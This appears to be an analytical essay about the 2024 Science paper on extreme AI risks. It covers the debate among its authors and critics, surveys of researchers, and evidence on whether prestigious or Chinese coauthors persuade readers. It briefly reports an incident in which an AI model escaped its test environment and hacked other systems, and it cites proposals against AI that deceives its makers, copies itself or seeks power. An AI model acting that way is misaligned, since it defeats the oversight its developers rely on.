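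LeCun also accused people warning about AI risk of giving "ammunition" to those who wanted to ban open AI research. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* describes his fear that a few US and Chinese companies would end up controlling AI. Neither version of the paper proposes a ban on open research. But the authors wanted developers of exceptionally capable systems to control access and protect them from state-sponsored hackers, and a company can't do that while letting anyone download the model. LeCun's worry therefore applies to the most powerful future systems but hardly to the small models used in most university research.

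Meta released its models openly, so Yann LeCun had a commercial reason to object. The Decoder doubts that this explains his views, because a researcher of his standing could choose his employer. Later events support that doubt. When Axios published *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he was executive chairman of another company, AMI Labs, and was still complaining that talk of extinction was making some high school students depressed.

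The three prize-winners disagree about the technology. LeCun told the Financial Times that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, according to Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. That answers a cruder argument than the one in the paper. The paper argues that money, influence and copies of itself could help a system reach almost any badly chosen goal, and it doesn't assume that AI will want power for its own sake.

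LeCun's better argument is that engineers can build AI systems that are safe by design. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he proposes hard-wiring objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. He says choosing these guardrails would be manageable because it resembles writing laws for people. Gillian Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts is directly relevant to that comparison, since it starts from the fact that nobody can write an agreement covering every situation. Courts and social norms fill the gaps for people, but it is unclear what would fill them for a machine. LeCun may have a solution, but in 2023 it was a research proposal.

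Bengio argued for caution in his reply. According to Business Insider, he said that LeCun had himself agreed that AI might reach human-level capabilities within a few years to a few decades, and that there was "too much uncertainty" with stakes this high. If they agreed about the timing, their disagreement was over how hard it would be to control such a system.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio joined the paper, while LeCun called their fears preposterous. The award can't settle their disagreement, because anyone who counts it in favour of the paper has to count it in favour of LeCun too.

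Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google Brain, was another well-known critic. That same week he accused large technology companies of lying about some AI risks to shut out competitors, according to VentureBeat, which reported the dispute alongside the preprint. His accusation was aimed at companies, so it applies poorly to a list with no representative of a frontier developer. Even LeCun thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though mistaken.

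### Did the authors speak for the field?

In the paper, the authors did not claim that the whole field shared their consensus. Russell was less careful in Oxford's press release, where he called the article "a consensus paper by leading experts", which readers could easily take to mean a consensus of the whole profession.

Surveys are a better guide to what the profession thinks. The table compares three of them.

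| Survey | People | What the researchers asked | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| University College London, summer 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Hopes and worries about AI, partly in open questions | Little concern about an existential threat |
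| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Probability and severity of 24 risks | 18 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030 |

The first result comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question. A median of 5% means that at least half of them put the probability at 5% or higher. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that very few researchers believe in such scenarios, unless believing in one means thinking it likely. The result also fits the authors' request that governments prepare for a possibility.

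O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran the University College London survey and, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tested more directly whether "a few powerful voices" represented the field. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, one of the team answered that the survey "suggests not". The two surveys contradict each other less than they seem to, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still name misinformation when asked what worries them about AI. But the University College London result suggests that the *Science* authors' priorities were unusual among AI researchers, even if their beliefs were not.

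Neither survey is very strong evidence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives response rates of 15% for its own survey and 4% for the London one, and criticises O'Donovan's team for not explaining clearly how they selected people. AI Impacts has an interest in criticising a rival survey, but a 4% response rate is low. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract more junior people and people keen to be heard. The London survey is also dated, because its team ran it before reasoning models appeared, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes.

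The newest of the three, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. These experts were more alarmed, but "catastrophic" could mean a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. They thought five risks had a more than 10% chance of reaching that level even if governments and companies took practical precautions. One was dangerous AI capabilities and another was weapons and cyberattacks, both central to the 2024 paper. The other three were the centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The 2024 paper's authors warn about AI in the hands of a few powerful actors and briefly mention inequity, but they don't discuss unemployment or AI's environmental costs.

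How a group is selected can affect its answers more than the question it is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Their average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The questions and dates differed a little, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the gap. An author list is at least as selective, since everyone on it has to agree to the text.

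Supporters can reasonably cite *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. If knowledge of the subject makes people worry, a group that has studied it is a better guide than a random sample of researchers. But people who already worry are also more likely to study it, and the survey can't separate the two effects. This defence also doesn't cover the whole list, because most of the authors had no earlier work on AI risk in the *Science* article's references.

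### Expertise in the wrong subject

In April 2026 LeCun made an argument about jobs that sceptics could also apply to the 2024 paper. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that AI could eliminate up to half of all tech jobs. Business Today (2026) reports that LeCun told people not to listen to Amodei, Bengio, Hinton or himself on that topic. In a post about Hinton, LeCun (2026) wrote that even brilliant AI scientists were the wrong people to ask about labour economics, and recommended five researchers who had studied it.

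Inventing a way to train neural networks takes different abilities from predicting what a society will do with them. The 2024 paper contains several kinds of claims, and the prize-winners' expertise covers some much better than others. Hinton and Bengio are very well qualified to judge whether anyone understands the inside of a large neural network. They have no special authority on whether licences or liability would make companies behave better, and Hadfield and Lan Xue know more about that.

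LeCun could refer readers to economists on jobs because they have decades of evidence about earlier technologies, but nobody has comparable evidence about losing control of a machine more capable than people. His confidence that the danger is small is also a forecast by an AI scientist, so the objection weakens both sides of the argument.

The authors partly avoid the problem by forecasting very little. They don't predict when dangerous AI will arrive, and they argue for preparation as a precaution. A reader can accept that argument without trusting Hinton as a forecaster, but must believe the danger is plausible enough to plan for. Hinton's knowledge of the technology gives his opinion on that question some weight.

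### Present harms and missing countries

Some researchers object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from what AI is already doing. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ABC News in July 2023 that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023). She said this three months before the preprint, so she cannot have meant its authors in particular. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who joined LeCun in debating Bengio and Tegmark (*Munk AI debate*), was also arguing about the danger itself. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are well-known critics of such warnings in general. None of these six critics is on the author list.

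The authors did use work from this side of the debate. They cite an AI Now policy brief arguing that the European Union should not exempt general-purpose AI from its AI Act, and *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks's book about the use of automated systems on poor people. Two of the coauthors, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, had helped write a paper on the harms of increasingly independent algorithms for a leading conference on fairness and accountability. So the list includes some expertise on present harms, but not the people best known for it.

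Adding a critic like West as a coauthor would have made the paper's claim that present and future harms are "not a question of either/or" much more convincing. As it stands, people mainly worried about future harms are assuring everyone else that there is no conflict. Such a critic might have refused, though, or asked for changes that the other authors wouldn't accept.

The coauthors also had different fears. In Oxford's press release, Philip Torr said that one of the biggest immediate risks was governments and industry using AI to control society, and he expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides if people were careful. Harari warned of human extinction in the same release. They had still agreed on a list of measures, which is easier than agreeing on the reasons for them and arguably more useful to a government.

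The missing countries are harder to excuse. Sheila McIlraith said in the release that AI's reach is global "and its governance needs to be as well", but nobody on the list worked in Africa, Latin America or India. The usual defence is that the strictest rules would fall on a few companies, nearly all in countries the list covers. That explains whom the authors needed to persuade, but it gives them no standing to speak for people elsewhere, who would live with the consequences of both the technology and the rules.

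### Networks and money

Hinton and Bengio had also become identified with one side by the time the preprint appeared. Schneier on Security (2023), a blog by the security expert Bruce Schneier, counts both "godfathers" among "the AI safety people", one of the camps in the AI debate. Readers who see them that way will take their names as a sign that this camp wrote the paper and discount it accordingly.

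A sceptic could go further and argue that friendships and funding within the AI safety community decided who was invited. The disclosures partly support this. Acharya and Brauner both list the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, among their affiliations, and Hadfield belonged to a RAND advisory group. Krueger was a research director for the British government's AI task force in 2023 and later joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit. These connections are normal for people who work on AI policy. The disclosures list positions rather than grants, so they do not show who funded anyone's research.

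Networks explain who heard about the paper better than they explain why people agreed to join. A well-known computer vision professor does not need AI safety organisations' approval to have a career. Abbeel had stayed out of the earlier letters, so he did not simply support whatever this community wrote.

The critics quoted here did not raise a more ordinary interest, which is research funding. Part of the safety spending that the authors asked for would come from public funders, and many of them worked at universities that could apply for it. Frank Hutter said openly in Oxford's release that academia needed "more public funding for trustworthy AI". Professors in every field ask for more research money, and they are often right to. But a wish for funding would not easily explain why the authors also asked for licensing and for government power to halt development, since both could restrict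 research.

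## Do famous or multinational author lists change minds?

A famous name greatly improves a paper's chances in peer review, but there is much less evidence that famous names change what readers believe. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on a list like the one Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann assembled, which included prize-winners, public figures and authors from rival countries, so the best available studies test only parts of the question.

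### One finance paper, three versions

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by two economists at Chapman University. Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in a report. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the paper, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

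The main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation had named nobody, so the author's name could not affect who agreed to take part.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |

This is a very large difference for identical text. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper better marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions.

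Two larger studies fit this result but are weaker evidence. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 conferences in computer science, the field of most of the authors that *Science*'s reviewers were judging. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, but those conferences may also differ in other ways. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* covers 156,015 submissions to physics journals that encouraged authors to hide their names. More prominent first authors were less likely to hide theirs, perhaps because they expected their names to help.

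The 2024 paper probably benefited in the same way if its reviewers saw the author list. They had no data to check, so reputation could influence their verdict more. But Huber and colleagues showed reviewers only one name, the corresponding author's. The 2024 paper's corresponding authors, Brauner and Mindermann, were much less famous than the three Turing Award winners at the top of the list. The experiment can't show how a reviewer weighs such a mixture, or whether a fourth prize-winner adds anything to the first. Yoshua Bengio's name may have been enough, as his five-author article that April suggests.

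### Telling people that scientists agree

An author list can also suggest that experts agree. Psychologists have studied a more explicit signal of agreement called the consensus message, a short statement such as "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate".

Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Seeing one message about scientific consensus raised people's estimate of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12. In a normal distribution, the first shift would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 71st percentile, and the second to about the 55th.

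Evidence is mixed on whether telling people that scientists agree also increases their support for a policy. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that consensus messages do increase support for public action on climate change. According to the model, people first correct their view of what scientists think, then change their own beliefs and feelings a little, and these small changes together lead them to support action. For vaccination, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that messages raised perceived scientific agreement by about 10 percentage points. People who thought scientists agreed were also more supportive of vaccination, but the experiments did not show that raising perceived agreement increased support.

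These results apply only loosely to the 2024 paper, because it had no percentage to report. AI experts also disagree about what to worry about most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 of them to pick their top three concerns from 24 risks. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%, and dangerous AI capabilities got 22%. An official who took the author list as a sign of consensus in the field would therefore have been misled, while the list probably wouldn't have persuaded an official who knew the field.

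An accurate summary of expert opinion could reassure people. Nathan Young and a coauthor tested eleven arguments in an informal poll of about 570 Americans, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one argument, and estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising their estimates, probably because, as a reader pointed out, it put the experts' figure at around 5%, while participants' initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

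The main round had 500 people, roughly 45 per argument, so the ranking is uncertain. A control argument about AI contributing to music production seemed about as compelling as the real ones. Still, the poll shows that citing experts can lower concern as well as raise it, depending on what the experts are reported to think.

### When a journal takes sides

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Zhang (2023) later told half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*).

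Among Donald Trump's supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. The survey then offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. News of the endorsement reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s article from 37% to 23%. It also lowered their trust in American scientists in general by about 0.15 standard deviations. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

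The 2024 paper was less provocative than an endorsement because it recommended laws and budgets and did not tell anyone how to vote. A closer comparison is an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, which Zhang contrasts with the *Nature* result. In that experiment, climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. Surprise also mattered in Zhang's experiment, because trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. Regular readers of the Policy Forum expect its authors to argue for policies.

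Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a national panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025 for *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. Views of AI scientists were less politically divided than views of climate scientists or scientists in general, but they were also the most negative of the three, largely because people doubted AI scientists' prudence. It is unclear whether this helps or hurts Geoffrey Hinton's credibility. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless might trust him more for warning about his own field, or might distrust him for having helped build it.

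### Experiments on warnings about AI

The most careful recent test of whether it matters who delivers a message about AI concerns energy use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its costs, or no text. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

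The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The positive text raised it by 20 and 21, respectively. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. This is only limited evidence against scientific authority, because the journalists were reporting scientists' findings and the scientist was an ordinary researcher, not someone as well known as Hinton. The negative texts also affected beliefs more than policy views, moving beliefs about the environment by 29 points on average and support for regulating AI companies by only 5, on a scale of the same length.

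The consultancy Engagious tested an appeal to famous names in focus groups of American liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026. The first script, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the consultants replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. That worked much better with both groups.

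Focus groups like these have no control group, and the consultants changed other parts of the script at the same time. The three men also had companies to promote. The 2024 paper largely avoided this problem because its organisers chose academics. The more interesting result may be that participants supported the six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In 2024 the organisers had no event like Hugging Face to point to, so they needed authority more than they would have two years later.

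Other studies varied the content of the warning but not who gave it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme, behind nearer harms such as lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. This supports the 2024 article's claim that people need not choose between the two. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding is about individuals and does not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention, which officials control.

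Prior knowledge seems to matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people before and after the Harvard event whose audience gave such high estimates of extinction risk. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The survey had no control group, and attendees spent an evening on the subject rather than reading a four-page article. Still, a minister new to AI is probably easier to persuade than an adviser who has followed the debate for years, and the adviser is more likely to read *Science*.

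### What officials trust

Most of these participants were members of the public. Carey Doberstein, a political scientist, ran an experiment on officials, described in UBC's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). He asked public servants in British Columbia to judge the credibility of several policy studies, and for half of them he switched the stated authors. Many found the same study more credible when it was attributed to a university than when it was attributed to a think tank or an advocacy group. A follow-up with policy analysts is titled *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017).

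This evidence is the best match for the 2024 paper's intended readers. It suggests that the organisers did well to fill the list with professors, whether or not any of them had won a prize. It doesn't show that fame adds credibility beyond a university affiliation, or that readers who find a study credible will act on it. Provincial analysts also read policy research as part of their job, while a head of government at a summit is more likely to see an aide's summary or a headline.

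### Authors from a rival country

No published experiment seems to have tested whether American or Chinese readers find a policy article more convincing when people from both countries wrote it. The nearest studies vary the message about China or the American who delivers it. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey experiment that compared arguments about a US–China arms race in AI. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, messages about the threat from China affected Republicans and Democrats similarly, regardless of who delivered them.

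Alfaro, Chen and Chor found in *Can Evidence Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy* that research evidence about trade could backfire with Americans, partly because it reminded them of their worries about China. Four Chinese addresses on an article about restricting AI might also backfire with a reader in Washington who suspects that Beijing wants American companies to slow down.

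They might also reassure that reader. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. A Chinese professor's call for the same rules addresses that worry, although he cannot bind China either. Whether his name persuades a reader is a separate question from whether governments treat it as a costly signal.

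An experiment could cheaply settle some of this by giving officials the same article with an American, a Chinese or a mixed author list. Researchers can reach officials in large numbers. *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence* sent invitations to nearly 9,000 of them in Peru, India and Tanzania and randomly varied how it described the academics involved.

### Publication, attention and persuasion

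The case for famous authors is strongest for getting published and fairly good for getting attention. When Huber and colleagues named Smith in the invitation to review a paper, 39% of those who replied agreed, compared with 31% when the invitation named nobody. Naming Inoua made no significant difference. Journalists also seem to respond to prizes. Reuters, for example, led its headline with Kahneman's Nobel.

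Emails about AI built around a story attracted as much interest from American state legislators as emails offering expert information, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 legislators and invite them to a webinar. The 2024 *Science* article consists almost entirely of expert information, and its author list was the most newsworthy thing about it.

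The evidence is weakest for changing a reader's view. Consensus messages have a small average effect on belief even when nearly all scientists agree, and scientists were more divided on extreme AI risk. A small average could still include a few readers who changed their views a lot, such as an official who had assumed that only cranks worried about losing control of AI. Seeing Hinton and Andrew Yao on the list might have convinced that official that the argument was worth reading, but no experiment has measured how often this happens.

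## Did Chinese coauthorship work as a diplomatic signal?

The Chinese coauthorship of the 2024 paper gave Western officials useful information about Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, but very little about what the Chinese government would do. All three appear repeatedly in the diplomacy that followed, though there is no evidence that the paper caused any of it.

Writing a policy article with people from a rival country resembles a Track II dialogue, such as the unofficial talks at Ditchley Park. In Track 1.5 talks, officials also attend in a private capacity. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, counts a dozen meetings of both kinds between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. People at such meetings can try out ideas that their governments aren't ready to endorse and can later disown. This makes the meetings possible but also makes it hard for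 an outsider to tell whose views a Chinese professor is expressing.

### A cheap signal from Beijing

An act is a costly signal if someone who didn't mean it would lose a lot by doing it. Promises to be careful with AI don't qualify, because a government that planned to race would make them too. Such a government would be much less likely to let foreign inspectors into a leading laboratory, because it would have much more to lose.

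Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept limits on its most advanced AI. The official guesses that a government willing to accept limits would let professors sign a paper like this one 90% of the time, and an unwilling one 70% of the time, since allowing four signatures requires almost no sacrifice. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the signatures should raise the official's estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36%. If a willing government would admit inspectors half the time and an unwilling one only 5% of the time, admitting inspectors should raise the estimate from 30% to 81%.

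The professors took some political risk by signing, so their names are a somewhat credible signal of what they personally believed. The government risked very little, because officials could have said the four were speaking for themselves if the paper had become embarrassing.

### Whose views were they?

A Western official could have taken the Chinese names as a sign of the coauthors' personal views, of views that Beijing tolerated, or of views that Beijing wanted foreigners to hear. The evidence for personal views is good for three of the four. Yao and Zhang signed the statements from the first three International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and Xue signed two of them. People rarely keep signing warnings they don't believe, particularly when the later ones bring little extra prestige. Qiqi Gao is not among the signatories on the dialogues' website, so an official had much less evidence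 of his personal views.

Beijing almost certainly tolerated the Chinese coauthors' participation. Singer and colleagues note that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials, who could have discouraged the authors or at least kept quiet about the paper. Tsinghua publicised it instead. Such tolerance isn't automatic, as Bertrand Russell found when scientists in China and the Soviet Union refused to sign his manifesto in 1955.

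In March 2024, between the preprint and the *Science* version, Yao, Zhang and Xue joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others at the second dialogue, in Beijing. The scientists then met senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about their statement, according to IDAIS. IDAIS organised the dialogue, and everyone at the meeting had reason to be polite, so the reported enthusiasm doesn't mean much. But the meeting would hardly have taken place if the government had objected to these contacts.

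Beijing is much less likely to have wanted the whole paper heard. It did like one theme, human control of AI, and Chinese officials were developing related rules. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 document in which a national standards committee told AI providers to watch for long-term risks and be cautious about systems able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The committee also wanted providers to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row, so extreme risk was only one of its concerns. Still, Western officials could learn more about Beijing's position from that document, or from President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, than from the 2024 paper's author list.

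The paper's proposed controls on access to the most capable models also conflicted with the Chinese government's promotion of open-source AI, so the paper would have been an odd choice for a diplomatic signal from Beijing.

The names were more useful as a guide to whom to contact. An American or British official who wanted to discuss licensing or safety tests with someone in China could now approach four people who had agreed to a detailed list of measures. Two of them sat on a ministry's advisory committee. This information is valuable even if it doesn't show what Beijing will accept.

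### How Tsinghua presented the paper

Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management posted a Chinese translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* on 27 May 2024, a week after publication, in the section of its website about its professors. The introduction names the three Turing Award winners first, then Daniel Kahneman, Zhang and Xue. It also gives the three Tsinghua authors' roles at the university's Institute for AI International Governance, which helped supply the translation. It doesn't mention Gao, who worked at a university in Shanghai.

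This looks like a university celebrating its staff. The introduction doesn't mention relations with the United States or the government's position on AI, which would be strange omissions if it were meant to announce a diplomatic breakthrough.

The translators kept the most alarming passages, including the warnings about human extinction and pervasive surveillance, but softened some of the proposals. They changed a call for governments to be ready to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems into a call to be ready to "manage" it. The Chinese version also does not include the call for regulators to require whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

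These changes are more likely the result of haste than of political caution. The translators also left out the harmless detail that the most powerful systems are trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and they printed the complete English text alongside their own. They kept the whistleblower proposal in the preceding paragraph, where someone trying to hide it would probably have cut it. Still, a Chinese official who read only the translation saw slightly milder rules than the four professors had signed.

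### The hopeful case

A LessWrong reader welcomed the preprint by Bengio and colleagues as an answer to the claim that China would develop advanced AI first. The reader also argued that there is no arms race unless people decide there is one, and that insisting on it could start one. The reader hoped that Chinese officials would ask their own leading researchers about the danger instead of dismissing it as a Western pretext.

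Those who hoped that Chinese coauthorship in *Science* would show Beijing that some of its scientists were worried underestimated what Chinese officials already knew. Singer and colleagues trace concern about catastrophic AI risks among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s, and the committee Xue chaired had put human control into a ministry's ethical norms in 2021.

But the reader was right that suspicion of Western motives would be an obstacle. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. A paper coauthored by Yao and Xue is harder to dismiss as an attempt at containment. Their coauthorship may therefore have done more to reassure readers in Beijing than to persuade anyone in Washington.

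Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest are the most useful China specialists for this side of the argument, because they credit international forums and publications with making AI safety respectable in China. But their examples are the Bletchley summit and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. They mention the 2024 paper only in a profile of Xue, as a sign of how outspoken he had been abroad. They conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents, so they would probably have noticed if the paper had been an important step.

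Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, sees a more limited value in contact. He expects self-interest to drive each side's decisions about safety, but warns that leaders who can't see what the other side is doing will "understandably assume the worst", as Thorbecke quotes him. On that view, a joint paper helps if it shows American officials that serious people in China are working on the problem, even if it doesn't show that the Chinese government is generous or agrees with the paper.

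### The sceptical case

None of the four Chinese authors could commit China to anything. They asked governments to be ready to halt dangerous development, but neither Xue's committee nor Yao's institute could halt a training run at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Their American coauthors had no such authority in the United States either, so the paper was an agreement between people who would all still have to persuade others at home.

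It was also an agreement among people who were unusual in China. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, is less central to leading Chinese developers' thinking than to their American rivals'. An American official who took Yao as typical would overestimate how much Chinese companies worry about losing control of such systems.

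In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (October 2026), Thorbecke reported that Beijing had dismissed some recent warnings as "fearmongering". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up, which is the opposite of the 2024 paper's aim.

Joint texts can also make signatories seem to agree more than they do. The best example is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a research centre at Tsinghua. She and Bengio both signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to IDAIS. But in a February 2025 newspaper article that Singer and colleagues describe, she challenged his warnings about open-source models. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier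 to find.

This is a serious disagreement, because many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese. Signatories can avoid it in a joint statement by agreeing to red lines without settling who may download the model. The 2024 paper left some room for the same disagreement by reserving its strictest rules for "exceptionally capable" future systems. Bengio and Xue could both agree to that wording and still disagree about whether a particular model had reached that level.

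The Chinese government may also benefit from safety diplomacy whether or not it intends to restrict AI. Singer and colleagues conclude that it probably supports China's new AI safety body mainly because it wants a place in global discussions. That wouldn't make Yao or Xue insincere, since a government can find it convenient to be represented abroad by people who mean what they say.

### Three more dialogues

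The scientists' meetings continued after Ditchley, and the same names kept appearing. The table uses the lists and summaries from IDAIS.

| Meeting | Authors of the 2024 paper taking part | Main proposals | Whom the scientists met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 8 signatories, including Yao, Zhang and Xue | Ban AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or enable weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
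| Venice, September 2024 | The same 8 signatories | Emergency agreements between countries; safety guarantees; research on verification | Policymakers, including a former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | At least 5 attended, including Yao and Xue | Mandatory safety tests; red lines that countries can verify | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

These meetings were better suited to diplomacy than the paper was. Participants could answer questions, change the wording and take the result straight to officials, whereas the paper depended on someone reading it.

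The dialogues also included people from industry, whom the organisers of the 2024 paper largely avoided. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research both signed in Beijing. Two months later, at the Seoul summit, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, according to Singer and colleagues. The timing doesn't prove that the Beijing meeting persuaded Zhipu to join, but the company could change how it tests its own models, so its promise was a stronger signal than another professor's signature.

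Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic version. Their record since then has been mixed. Thorbecke reports that Concordia AI found only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year, but that monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

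### China's AI safety institute

In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Singer and colleagues say it gives Yao, Xue and Fu a formal platform. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Two institutes, one led by Xue and the other by Yao, hosted the launch.

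CnAISDA has a smaller role than its foreign counterparts. When Singer and colleagues wrote about it in June 2025, it seemed to have no dedicated staff or budget, and its main function was to represent China in international discussions. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests advanced models. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Its website seemed to be only in English.

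According to the same researchers, some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted an institute of their own after Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley in November 2023. Several Chinese panellists openly supported the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, after the physicist Max Tegmark raised it. The conference took place a few weeks after the *Science* article came out, but Singer and colleagues don't connect the two.

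The wording of the launch document gives a little more evidence. It calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Participants in Venice had discussed early warning thresholds five months earlier, and both Yao and Xue signed the statement from that meeting. The 2024 paper similarly proposes rules that take effect when AI reaches certain capability milestones, but it doesn't use the phrase. The Chinese translation renders "milestones" as "thresholds", though the word is too common to prove much.

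The Ditchley signatories also called AI safety a "global public good" in October 2023. Xue then led the drafting of a report on that idea by several Chinese institutions, published in July 2024, and the Venice participants built their statement around it in September. Neither version of the paper contains the phrase. If Yao and Xue carried ideas between Western and Chinese discussions, they probably did so mainly through the dialogues and only slightly through the paper.

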